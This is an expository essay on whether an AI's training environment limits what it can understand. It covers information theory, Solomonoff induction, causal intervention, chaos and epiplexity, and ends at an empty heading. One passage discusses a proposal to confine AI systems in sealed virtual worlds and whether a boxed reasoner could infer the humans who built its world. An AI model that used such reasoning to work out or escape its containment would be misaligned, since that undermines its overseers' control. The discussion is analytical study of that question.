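# Whether a Learning Environment Limits What an AI Can Understand, and What Simulators Can Teach

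## What does it mean for an environment to limit understanding?

An artificial intelligence learns from an environment, which may be a body of text, a game, a simulation or the physical world. Some writers hold that the richness of this environment limits what the AI can understand, and that a simulated world can teach it nothing the programmer did not already understand. The idea that much of what looks like intelligence comes from the surroundings is older than modern machine learning. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, illustrated it in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (third edition, 1996), with an ant crossing a beach towards its nest. The ant climbs steep dunes at an angle and goes round pebbles, so its path looks irregular and hard to describe. Yet the ant may be following only a few rules, and Simon attributed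 the path's complexity to the surface of the beach. Another small creature heading for the same spot might take a similar path.

Simon then extended his hypothesis about the ant to human beings, with two qualifications. He limited it to thinking, leaving out "glands and viscera", and he counted a person's memory as part of the environment the person adapts to. Counting memory this way makes the hypothesis easier to defend but much weaker, since most of what a person has learned then belongs to the environment.

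Simon was explaining behavior, not limits on learning. On a flat beach, the same ant would walk straight home. It would still have the skill to get around pebbles, but its path wouldn't show it. A system that starts with almost no skills and has to learn from experience to go around obstacles may never learn to do so on a flat beach. How serious that is depends on what exactly the beach lacks.

### Learning by acting and learning from a record

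Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define the standard terms in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error. The learner is the agent, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step the agent receives an observation, which is some representation of the environment's state, and selects an action. One step later it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. In chess, the observation is the board, the action is a move, and the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over time. In the simplest setting, the function p(s′, r | s, a) fully describes the environment by giving the probability of the next state s′ and reward r when the agent takes action a in state s.

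Sutton and Barto count anything an agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, so a robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment even though they are part of the robot's body. This boundary limits what the agent controls, but the agent may still know a great deal about what lies beyond it.

The word "environment" here also covers a fixed dataset, such as the text on which a company trains a language model. A dataset supplies observations but does not respond to anything the learner does, which can greatly limit what the learner finds out. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) uses the example of the weather and a barometer. The two change together, so a table of their readings fits equally well with the weather driving the barometer or the barometer driving the weather. Someone who pushes the needle to "storm" and sees the sky stay clear learns at once that the barometer does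 not drive the weather. In general, according to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), a learner cannot identify causes from passively collected data, although it sometimes can if it already knows which variables may influence which.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine et al., 2020) examines a similar problem in agents that must learn to act well from a fixed record of someone else's actions. Such an agent cannot explore, so if the record contains no example of a highly rewarding situation, the agent may have no way to discover that the situation exists. To do better than the behavior in the record, it must also judge what would have happened under different actions, and it cannot check that judgment.

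Errors can also accumulate over a task. Levine and colleagues give a worst-case result for an agent that learns to copy correct actions and makes mistakes at rate ε on the kinds of states in its data. Over a task of H steps, the best available guarantee allows mistakes to grow as H²ε, because the agent has H chances to slip, and one slip can carry it into unfamiliar states where it may keep making mistakes until the task ends. If the agent can instead visit states by its own actions and receive the correct action for each, the guarantee improves to Hε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound falls from 10 mistakes to 0.1, ignoring constant factors. Part of the improvement comes from the teacher who labels the new states, so it can't be attributed to acting alone.

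A dataset can record interventions that other people made, which makes the contrast less sharp. A system that reads reports of experiments gets some of the benefit of experimenting without running them itself. David Silver, a prominent machine learning researcher, thinks this leaves out the main question. In a talk that Physics World reported, he said that giving an AI the knowledge humans already have does not explain how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

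### Two ways to measure richness

Calling an environment "rich" is vague until somebody attaches a number to it. The most familiar candidate is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record an outcome, given the probabilities of the possible outcomes:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

For a fair coin, each side has probability ½, and the sum is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit per flip. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, heads contributes 0.9 × 0.152 and tails 0.1 × 3.322, for a total of about 0.47 bits per flip. A good code therefore needs about 1,000 bits to record 1,000 flips of the fair coin but only about 470 for the biased coin, whose long runs of heads can be recorded in very few bits.

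The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Unlike entropy, it is defined for a single object rather than for a source with probabilities. For example, the Python command print("01" * 500000) produces a string of a million bits in 20 characters, or 160 bits at eight bits per character. A million flips of a fair coin almost certainly have no program much shorter than the string itself, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Fewer than one string in 1,024 therefore has a program that saves more than ten bits. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed amount. No program can compute the exact complexity of every string, but any file compressor gives an upper bound.

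Both measures give their highest marks to coin flips, from which there is nothing to learn except that the coin is fair. So neither measures how much an environment has to teach, and a recent alternative called epiplexity tries to count only the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. The two can also come apart. The first million binary digits of π look like fair coin flips to any simple statistical test, at about one bit per digit, yet a short program prints them all. (Kolmogorov complexity also underlies Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favors short programs.)

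### What counts as understanding

Here, "understanding" means having a model of how something works that gives correct predictions or actions in cases unlike those seen in training. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, by the philosopher David Freeborn (2026), gives a similar definition. It requires an internal model that tracks real regularities in its target and from which the system can derive its predictions, rather than reach them by luck or rote. On this account, understanding comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between the past positions in his tables. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, Newton could derive the ellipse from an inverse-square force, and Gauss could derive the inverse square from the way a field spreads out in three dimensions. All four could predict the planets'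 positions, but each successive model allowed more to be derived from it.

A system with no model at all can make good predictions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant of Connect Four with seven columns, in which players keep dropping disks until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will always make a legal move when no column is full. With 1,000 rows and every column height equally likely, no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of positions, so the program would get a nearly perfect score on a test of whether its moves are legal.

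The same team trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks chose legal turns almost every time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' outputs contained streets that could not physically exist, and the networks performed far worse when forced to take detours. The team concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map.

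Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network trained on random walks and found that it contained an accurate map. From its internal activity, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on rides held out from the analysis. When they edited the position that the network had encoded, its next move changed to suit the new position, which showed that it was using the map. The network made illegal turns mostly because it lost track of where it was, typically late in a long ride with the destination still far off, a situation that almost never occurred in training. By the definition above, the network partly understood Manhattan's streets, because it had a model of them but could not always use it in unfamiliar cases. Judging by its behavior alone, people had first overestimated its understanding and then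 underestimated it.

Some philosophers expect more than this from understanding. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) borrows Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment about a computer, built from dominoes, that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one particular domino never falls. A system that tracked every domino could predict this perfectly, but could explain it only by pointing to the neighboring dominoes, which did not fall either. The better explanation is that 641 is prime. The working definition captures some of this, since a system that understood this explanation could say what the domino would do for the next number without simulating the whole table. But the paper also follows Karl Popper in holding that understanding Bohr's model of the atom requires knowing which problem Bohr introduced it to solve, and a system could pass every test of prediction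 without knowing that.

### Four claims, and a video game that separates them

Writers who say that an environment limits understanding may mean one of four things. The observations may not contain the answer. The environment may not reward looking for it. A simulator may contain only what its maker knew, or the learner may fail to extract the information that is there. A single example can show how these differ.

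An AI might have no experience beyond one simple video game. It sees the screen, presses buttons and scores points for reaching the right-hand edge. Things fall because the program adds the same amount to their downward speed on every frame. The game also has crates of different weights and a locked door that earns a large bonus when opened. The door's four-digit code changes every minute. A short formula computes each code from the last, and a wall in the game displays all the old codes.

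However long it played, this AI could not learn whether gravity on the real Earth weakens with height, because gravity in the game is the same everywhere. It might think of an inverse-square law as one possibility among many, but it would need different observations to have any grounds for preferring it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist writing as OneManyNone, calls this limit the "maximum inference" that data allow. It gives a simpler example: even a superintelligence told that someone has three siblings, the first male and the second female, could not work out the sex of the third.

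Heavier crates slide less when the character pushes them, and the screen shows this every time. But the character can jump over every crate, so an AI can earn full marks for reaching the edge without learning anything about weight. The AI can see the evidence but has no incentive to learn from it. Changing the scoring would fix this without changing what the screen shows, and training the AI to predict the next frame might fix it too. Richard Ngo makes the general case in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, a 2020 essay on how AI might reach general intelligence. Ngo points out that people once expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but they produced systems that were good at those particular games. One commenter objected that researchers at the time already had plenty of unsolved environments, and Ngo granted that the language model GPT-3 had moved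 him towards thinking the environment mattered less than he had supposed.

What the programmer knew is a separate question again. Suppose that the programmer believes heavy things fall faster and writes the game that way. The AI will learn the mistake, and nothing in the game can correct it. But a programmer who wrote every rule may still have no idea which route through the level is fastest, or that two crates landing together let the character slip through a wall. An AI could find out both. So "only what its maker knew" is far more plausible about a game's rules than about their consequences. Nor does the maker's knowledge settle what the observations contain. The programmer may know Newton's law by heart and leave it out, or may play footage of a real bouncing ball on a screen inside the game, where the AI can measure a motion that the programmer never understood. (Some alignment writers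 call language models themselves "simulators", because they can imitate many different speakers; that is a different use of the word, which here means a program that stands in for an environment during training.)

The remaining case is the door, where the old codes are on the wall, the bonus rewards anyone who can predict the next one, and the programmer knows the formula. An AI may still see only noise in the codes. Sutton and Barto make a related point that people can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. OneManyNone's example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The map determines the answer, but 20 cities already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, so a learner needs a better method than trying them all. More play in the same game might not help an AI predict the door's next code. More computing power might, or a more suitable inductive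 bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations over others before it sees the data.

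## How much can any learner infer from what it observes?

An AI that sees only noise in the door's codes may just lack computing power. To find out what can be inferred from the codes themselves, we can imagine a learner with unlimited computing power, which can check every possible explanation against everything it has seen. If this learner can't infer something from a set of observations, no real AI can either, except by luck or by using something it already knew.

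### Counting the evidence

Suppose the unlimited learner knows that the door's formula multiplies the last code by one whole number, adds another and keeps the final four digits. Both numbers can be anything from 0 to 9,999, so there are 100 million possible formulas. The wall shows the codes 0012, 7529 and 8086, in that order. The step from the first code to the second leaves 10,000 formulas, because for each multiplier only one added number gives the right result. The next step leaves only one formula, which multiplies by 3,121 and adds 77. The next code must be 6483, so the learner can now open the door.

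Singling out one of N equally likely hypotheses generally takes log₂(N) bits of evidence, because a learner can expect one bit to rule out at most half of the remaining hypotheses. Singling out one of 100 million formulas takes 26.6 bits, and each new four-digit code supplies log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives an example with 100 million hypotheses and too little evidence. If a false hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of passing a test, the test supplies about 20 bits, and about a hundred of the 100 million hypotheses would pass.

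Most observations provide less information than they could. *Less Evidence is Better* illustrates this with a game in which a player guesses a number by asking yes-or-no questions. The best question splits the possibilities evenly and yields one bit, so seven such questions are enough to identify a number from 1 to 128. Asking whether the number is prime yields 0.80 bits on average, because only 31 of the 128 numbers are prime. Asking whether it is divisible by 7 yields 0.59 bits.

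When hypotheses are not equally likely, or only make an observation more or less probable, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after an observation x:

P(H | x) = P(x | H) P(H) / Σ P(x | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis beforehand, P(x | H) is the probability that it gave to the observation, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The sum cancels when a learner compares just two of them:

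P(H₁ | x) / P(H₂ | x) = [P(x | H₁) / P(x | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

A few words can greatly change the odds of a hypothesis. Mark Xu puts the odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu at 1 to a million, and at 20 to 1 once the stranger has given that name. That is an increase by a factor of 20 million, or about 24 bits of evidence. A long video, on the other hand, may provide no evidence on some question. If the video is equally probable under two hypotheses, it doesn't change the odds between them, however large the file is.

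### Solomonoff induction

The learner at the door knew what kind of formula to look for. Without that knowledge, it would need a starting probability for every possible hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to assign these probabilities in 1964. His method treats every computer program as a hypothesis and gives a program of L bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of its weight. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.) The learner runs all the programs, discards those whose output contradicts the observations, and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest.

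If a program 1,000 bits long generates the sequence, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends. Each time the vote goes wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining voting weight. It never discards the true program, which has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the total can halve at most 1,000 times. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a slightly looser bound of about 1.4 mistakes per bit of program. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes a similar guarantee for environments that involve chance. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the expected gap between the learner's probabilities and the true ones, added up over all time, is at most ln(1/w).

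This result means that a learner does not need to be given the right concepts in advance, as long as some program generates what it observes. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the learner can predict well without identifying that program, and that two programs that always agree about the observations can both keep their weight forever.

As with Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of programming language can change program lengths by a fixed amount. This hardly matters over an endless sequence but can matter a lot when the learner has seen only three pictures. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, because no general method can tell a slow program from one that will never produce another bit, but it is useful here as an upper limit on what a learner can infer.

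### A perfect reasoner inside Pac-Man

In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, jacob_cannell (2010) argued that even a perfect reasoner, if confined to an environment as poor as the world of Pac-Man, could never learn about anything as complex as human beings. The reasoner he used was AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The argument was part of a proposal to keep AI systems in sealed virtual worlds.

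A reader asked how anyone could be sure of this. jacob_cannell replied that a simple set of rules explains everything that happens in Pac-Man, and that infinitely many longer sets explain it just as well. In one of these, apes evolve into humans, who invent Pac-Man and trap AIXI inside it. Since nothing in the game favors this story over the simple rules, AIXI has to settle for the simple rules.

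According to this reply, AIXI can form the hypothesis that humans exist, because every program has some weight from the start, including one that simulates a universe with humans in it. But AIXI cannot confirm the hypothesis. If that program is k bits longer than the rules of the game and the two always predict the same thing, the odds in its favor stay at 2⁻ᵏ to 1 through any number of games. For k = 1,000, that is about one in 10³⁰¹. Acting makes no difference, as long as both programs predict the same response to every move.

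So the argument works if the shortest explanation of the game leaves humans out. That is more plausible for a bare maze with a few rules than for the 1980 arcade game, which has cherries, ghosts with individual habits and a high-score display. Its code took up about 16 kilobytes, or some 130,000 bits, before counting the graphics. Another program could simulate a universe from the laws of physics and specify the location of one arcade machine in it. If the laws and the location take few bits to specify, this program might be shorter, and AIXI would then conclude, without ever seeing a person, that somebody had made the game. Nobody knows which program is shorter, so it's too strong to say, as jacob_cannell did, that the argument's conclusion is as certain as arithmetic.

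The same reader raised a more practical objection, that an AI in a game with human players could learn a lot about them. It would observe their choices, reaction times and mistakes, so the simple rules of the game would no longer predict everything AIXI saw.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made the opposite kind of claim in *That Alien Message* (2008), a story in which humanity receives pictures from another universe through flickering stars. People collect 4,194,304 bits over a month and a half, study them for years and work out that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space. Yudkowsky used the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though the theory would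 be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics".

The number of bits is not an obstacle. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels at 24 bits per pixel holds 7.4 million bits, so three frames hold about 22 million. One participant in the later debate guessed that a program could express general relativity in less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. Even if the frames were compressed a hundredfold, they would still hold more than 25 times as many bits as that program.

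But very few of those bits bear on gravity. At 30 frames per second, an apple released in the first frame has fallen half a centimeter by the second and 2.2 centimeters by the third. If the picture is a meter wide, a pixel covers 1.6 millimeters, so the learner can easily see the apple speeding up. It needs a fourth frame to check that the acceleration is constant, because a constant acceleration will fit any three positions exactly.

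Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is far harder. According to general relativity, clocks run faster higher up, by a fraction gh/c² over a height h near the ground. For one meter this is 9.8 / (3 × 10⁸)², or about 1 part in 10¹⁶, which is one second in 290 million years. A correction of that size to the apple's fall would move it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ meters in the third frame, about a thousandth of the width of a proton. If the learner can locate the apple to within a tenth of a pixel, each frame gives about 10⁻²⁸ bits of evidence about which theory is right. The webcam would have to film falling apples for hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe to collect one bit.

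In *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023), titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, argues that even Newton's theory couldn't be deduced from a video of falling apples. The video shows two apples falling side by side without approaching each other. To someone who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. Two 100-gram apples half a meter apart do pull on each other, but each accelerates at only 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ meters per second squared (titotal's figure is ten times too small, which doesn't affect the argument). In ten seconds each would move about a nanometer, and a light breeze pushes several billion times harder.

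Other explanations fit the frames just as well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture, with its center millions of times farther away. titotal also revealed that the apple and the grass in the essay's pictures were computer graphics. The programs that made them didn't contain either theory of gravity, so a learner that deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed.

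Some readers pointed out that a real photograph also records light, and that shadows, refraction and color might lead a superintelligence to the laws of electromagnetism and from there to relativity. titotal answered that a webcam reduces the spectrum at each point to three numbers, which is too little to reconstruct it. Another reader argued that any full hypothesis must also describe the camera, the apple and how the camera records the apple, and that this takes far more bits than the laws of physics. Most of those extra bits are the same for Newton's and Einstein's theories, so they cancel when the learner compares the two. They still count against both theories when the learner compares them with the plain rule that things in the picture accelerate downwards.

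The best reply was about simplicity. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same thing at this scale, so the learner should prefer whichever is shorter to write down. titotal thought Newton's was plainly shorter. The reader countered that Einstein's equation is very compact for someone used to curved geometry, and that Newton's looks simple partly because people take flat space for granted. Here again, the choice of language adds a fixed amount to a theory's length, and three frames are too little data to outweigh it.

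On a literal reading, then, Yudkowsky's claim is true and not very surprising. An ideal learner already considers general relativity before it sees the first frame, along with every other theory that a program can express. titotal was attacking the stronger claim that the learner would give general relativity a high probability, and found the weaker claim not very interesting because a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the right equations. That is a bit unfair, since a learner with a ranked list of theories is much better placed than the monkey. But titotal is right that the frames would not justify giving general relativity a high probability.

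Yudkowsky's other writing supports this. *That Alien Message* grants that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Einstein reportedly said he would feel sorry for God if the 1919 eclipse observations went against his theory. *Einstein's Arrogance* argues that he must already have had enough evidence to pick out the right equations from a vast number of alternatives, and so had good reason to be sure of them. One commenter objected that most theorists who feel sure are wrong, and that Einstein may have been lucky. If Yudkowsky was right, though, Einstein's evidence came from other people's work on light, motion and the planets, while the superintelligence at the webcam has only the apple. Einstein knew, for example, that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allows.

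### Watching and intervening

A ranked list of theories is most useful to a learner that can act on it. Suppose one room of the video game has a red lamp and a green lamp. Each is on half the time, and on each visit there is a 90% chance that they match. The red lamp may control the green one, the green may control the red, or a hidden switch may control both.

| Hypothesis | Both on, when the AI only watches | Green on, after the AI turns red on | Red on, after the AI turns green on |
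| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red controls green | 45% | 90% | 50% |
| Green controls red | 45% | 50% | 90% |
| A hidden switch controls both | 45% | 50% | 50% |

If an AI only watches, any record it could collect is equally likely under all three hypotheses, so the odds between them never change, even after a trillion visits and with unlimited computing power. Timing might help a little. If the red lamp always changed a second before the green one, the green could not be controlling the red, but a hidden switch with a delay would still fit.

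If the AI itself can turn on the red lamp, the hypotheses make different predictions. If red does control green, each trial provides an average of 0.53 bits of evidence against each of the other two hypotheses. This is the one bit needed to record a fair coin flip, minus the average of 0.47 bits needed for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Twenty trials would typically be enough for odds of about 1,500 to 1 in favor of the correct hypothesis over either alternative.

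An AI that only has to predict the lamps doesn't need to know which lamp controls which, because its forecasts are the same in all three cases. It would need to know if somebody asked it to turn the green lamp on. So a learner can predict its data as well as possible and still lack the model it would need for acting.

The apple is a similar case. Inside a small closed box, a planet's gravity and a rocket's acceleration look almost identical. But a learner that could carry the apple one meter higher and drop it again would find that on Earth it accelerates about 3 parts in 10 million more slowly the second time, whereas in a rocket the two drops would be practically the same. titotal's example is Henry Cavendish, who measured the pull between two balls directly. He needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air, and as titotal says, nobody performs such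 an experiment by accident. Physicists at the US standards institute NIST also intervened to detect general relativity's effect on clocks in 2010. They raised one of two clocks by about 33 centimeters, and could measure the effect only because the clocks were extremely precise.

### Chaos

For some systems, even a learner that knows the exact law and can run any experiment will soon fail to predict what happens. One simple system takes a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly doubles it, dropping the whole-number part each time. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. In binary, each doubling moves the digits one place to the left and drops the first one. If a learner has measured the starting number to 20 binary digits, or about one part in a million, all of those digits are gone after 20 steps, and the measurement no longer helps it predict the next number. A measurement a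 thousand times more precise extends its predictions by only about ten steps.

Systems of this kind are called chaotic. A small initial error δ grows roughly as δe^(λt), where λ measures how fast the system magnifies errors. If the learner can tolerate an error of Δ, its forecasts remain useful for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, each further extension of a forecast requires multiplying the precision again. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the weather as the standard example and puts the useful range of forecasts at about ten days, after which historical averages are more accurate. Better instruments and models can extend such a range somewhat. But quantum uncertainty limits how precisely anyone can measure the starting state, and in a chaotic system errors on the scale of atoms can grow to visible size surprisingly quickly. Greater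 intelligence cannot make up for this missing precision.

This limits prediction much more than understanding. A learner that knows the doubling rule understands the system as well as anyone could, since it can give the right answer for any starting number given exactly. It can also predict that, from almost any starting point, the sequence will spend half its time below ½. If it can measure the system again every few steps, its short forecasts can stay accurate indefinitely. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the long-run statistics shift unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behavior impossible to predict, although they describe the question as partly unsolved.

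### What a real learner can compute

For the door's codes, the unlimited learner checked 100 million formulas, which a modern computer could do in seconds. But often the evidence is sufficient and the search would still take far too long. English text, for example, takes eight bits per letter to store but has only about 1.5 bits of unpredictability, so each encrypted letter gives roughly 6.5 bits of evidence about the key. Twenty letters are enough to single out one 128-bit key. Yet trying all the keys at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years, and unless the cipher has a weakness, there may be no way to find the key much faster.

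OneManyNone's essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* distinguishes the most that can be inferred from data from what a learner can compute from them. OneManyNone assumed for the sake of argument that three frames of an apple contain the theory of gravity, but still thought that no superintelligence would find it there, because a learner builds each inference on earlier ones, as a child learns to multiply before learning about exponents. A learner can skip steps only by reusing something it worked out earlier or had built in. On this view, a mind that is superintelligent but knows nothing is a contradiction, because most of what we call intelligence is a stock of reusable ideas.

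OneManyNone admits that hard problems like route planning do not prove any such limit for learning in general, and does not say in the essay how many steps it would take to infer gravity. One reader thought AlphaZero's learning was neither slow nor narrow. The program taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human, starting from just the rules. But it did this by playing an enormous number of games against itself, which is at least consistent with the claim that the processing has to happen somewhere.

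Training a model to predict sequences from many environments pushes it towards the ideal weighted vote. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) analyse what happens if training stops slightly short, so that the model's total loss is η bits worse than the ideal on average. They find that the extra prediction error, averaged over all environments, is only of order η. In a single environment of Kolmogorov complexity K, however, the extra error can be as large as η × 2ᴷ, up to a constant factor, whereas the ideal learner's whole error is of order K.

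The proof shows how a nearly perfect learner can fail badly. Suppose a model copies the ideal learner everywhere except after one opening sequence, to which the ideal learner assigns a probability of about one in a billion. After that opening, the model's predictions are random for the next million steps. On average, this adds about a thousandth of a bit to its total loss, which no ordinary benchmark would detect. But in an environment that always begins with that opening, the model is useless for a million steps, while the ideal learner might make a few dozen mistakes.

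This is a worst case, and real models need not fail this way. But a learner can do very well on its training data as a whole and still learn almost nothing about some rare part of it, even though the data contained the evidence. Li and Teng also show that the extra error shrinks when the rare environments become more common in training. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the extra error, averaged over the environments in use, is at most of order log C + Cη. They take this as a reason to add artificial data for important kinds of task that ordinary data seldom contain.

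## Is a world with more entropy a better teacher?

Li and Teng advise adding artificial data for important tasks, but this leaves open what kind to add. The classical measures of richness are a poor guide, because television static would score highest on them. On a screen of 640 by 480 pixels, each black or white at random and redrawn 30 times a second, static has an entropy of 9.2 million bits per second, the most possible for a black-and-white picture at that size and frame rate. Yet a learner can find out only that each pixel is equally likely to be black or white, and one frame is nearly enough for that. A blank screen has no entropy and also teaches nothing. A film on the same screen has much less entropy than static, because most pixels resemble their neighbors and most frames resemble the one before, and a learner can learn from these resemblances.

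### Why computation seems unable to add anything

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity share a property that seems to limit every simulator: running a program on some data can hardly raise them. For Kolmogorov complexity, the bound is

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where x is the data, f is the program that transforms it and c is a small constant. The proof is short. To print f(x), run the shortest program for x and pass its output to f. Suppose a video game takes up 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, and plays itself with no outside input. A recording of its first billion frames would fill many disks, but the recording's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 800,030 bits, with the extra 30 bits stating when to stop.

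The data processing inequality is a similar bound on information about something in particular. The mutual information I(X; W) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W, on average. If someone computes Y from X without consulting W again, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Once X is known, Y adds no information about W, so X and Y together contain exactly as much information about W as X alone. Y can't contain more than the two together, so it can't contain more than X. For example, W could be the number on a license plate, X a blurred photograph of it, and Y a version of the photograph sharpened by software. Sharpening may make the number easier to read, but it can't add information about the number.

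If a programmer has measured the strength of gravity to three digits and builds a simulator with that value, an AI inside it can't learn the real fourth digit, however long the simulation runs. But the AI may still have other new things to learn there.

### A civilization in 400 bits

Yudkowsky discussed a version of this question in his 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. He was answering an argument that an AI cut off from the world could not make itself smarter, because the Kolmogorov complexity of a closed system cannot increase. The argument relied on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. A program that solves this for all programs up to a certain size must itself be at least about that large. It seems to follow that an AI must take in complexity from outside to solve the problem for larger programs.

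Yudkowsky replied that this does not follow. A program's size limits how much of the halting problem it can solve, but a bigger program does not necessarily solve more of it. "Swallowing a bucket of random bits will increase your Kolmogorov complexity too," he wrote.

His main example is a program about 400 bits long that simulates a universe. Life evolves there, develops science and builds a civilization that spans galaxies. Everything this civilization ever learns has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 400 bits. A single human brain has far more, because describing one particular brain means picking it out from all the possible ones, but this clearly doesn't make the brain better at mathematics than the civilization.

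Yudkowsky thought that looking at the stars helps you find out where you are in the universe, but not learn new mathematics. A closed mind with unlimited memory could write out every experience it might have, along with its reactions. So no experience could give it a justified mathematical belief that it couldn't have reached without observing the world. He accepted a limit on what such a mind could work out, but put it at the level of that vast civilization.

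The essay makes a good case that Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of ability. But its examples need unlimited computing power, and Yudkowsky granted that a mind running on a laptop might be more limited in practice. A real AI cannot write out all its possible experiences. An AI that is shown a proof it would have needed a billion years to find has gained something, even though the gain is almost nothing by the Kolmogorov bound. Measuring that gain requires taking the learner's computing power into account.

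### Separating structure from noise

The idea of adding a time limit appeared earlier in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He considered a simple system that changes step by step. A program only about log(t) bits long can compute the system's state after t steps, but it takes longer to run as t grows. The shortest program that finishes within a time limit may be much longer.

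Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, combine a time limit with a two-part code. To record a dataset X, someone first writes down a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and then records the actual data using those probabilities. The expected total length is

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over the datasets that the source might produce. Only programs that run within a time limit T are allowed. If P* is the allowed program with the smallest total, then |P*| is the epiplexity of the data, and E[log₂ 1/P*(X)] is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity counts the structure that a learner with this much time can extract, and time-bounded entropy counts what still looks random to it.

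Some invented numbers show how the two parts trade off. Suppose that only three programs for recording English text are fast enough:

| What the program contains | Its length | Total for 1 million letters | Total for 100 million letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter frequencies | 500 bits | 4.1 million bits | 410 million bits |
| Common words | 100,000 bits | 2.6 million bits | 250 million bits |
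| Words, grammar and topics | 5 million bits | 6.5 million bits | 155 million bits |

For a million letters, the program with common words gives the smallest total, so the epiplexity is 100,000 bits. The longest program predicts better, but its extra length is greater than the number of bits it saves. With a hundred times as much text, the savings exceed the extra length, and the epiplexity rises to 5 million bits. For static, no program can do better than one that treats every pixel as a coin flip. That program is very short, so any amount of static has almost no epiplexity.

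The Kolmogorov bound still holds, but the short program it refers to may be too slow for the learner to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post by Suhas Kotha, gives the example of all the theorems that Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, can verify. A short program could find them by trying every string of symbols and keeping those that pass the check. A learner without time for that would need a much longer program containing reusable mathematical patterns. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaZero, whose strategy takes up megabytes even though the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes.

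What the learner already has also matters. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a model that learns about risk from the output of a program that simulates financial crises. The model has to discover the patterns for itself. If it also receives the simulator's code and has enough time to run it, there may be almost nothing left to discover.

Separating structure from noise is harder than the definition suggests. Bloem and colleagues, in *Two Problems for Sophistication* (2015), examined older measures of structure and concluded that an objective one may be impossible. The table suggests one way this problem could arise. If two programs had nearly equal totals but very different lengths, switching to another programming language could change which one was best and make the epiplexity jump. Finzi and colleagues openly make their measure depend on the learner's computing power, but this jump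 would come only from the choice of programming language.

### Randomness from a short program

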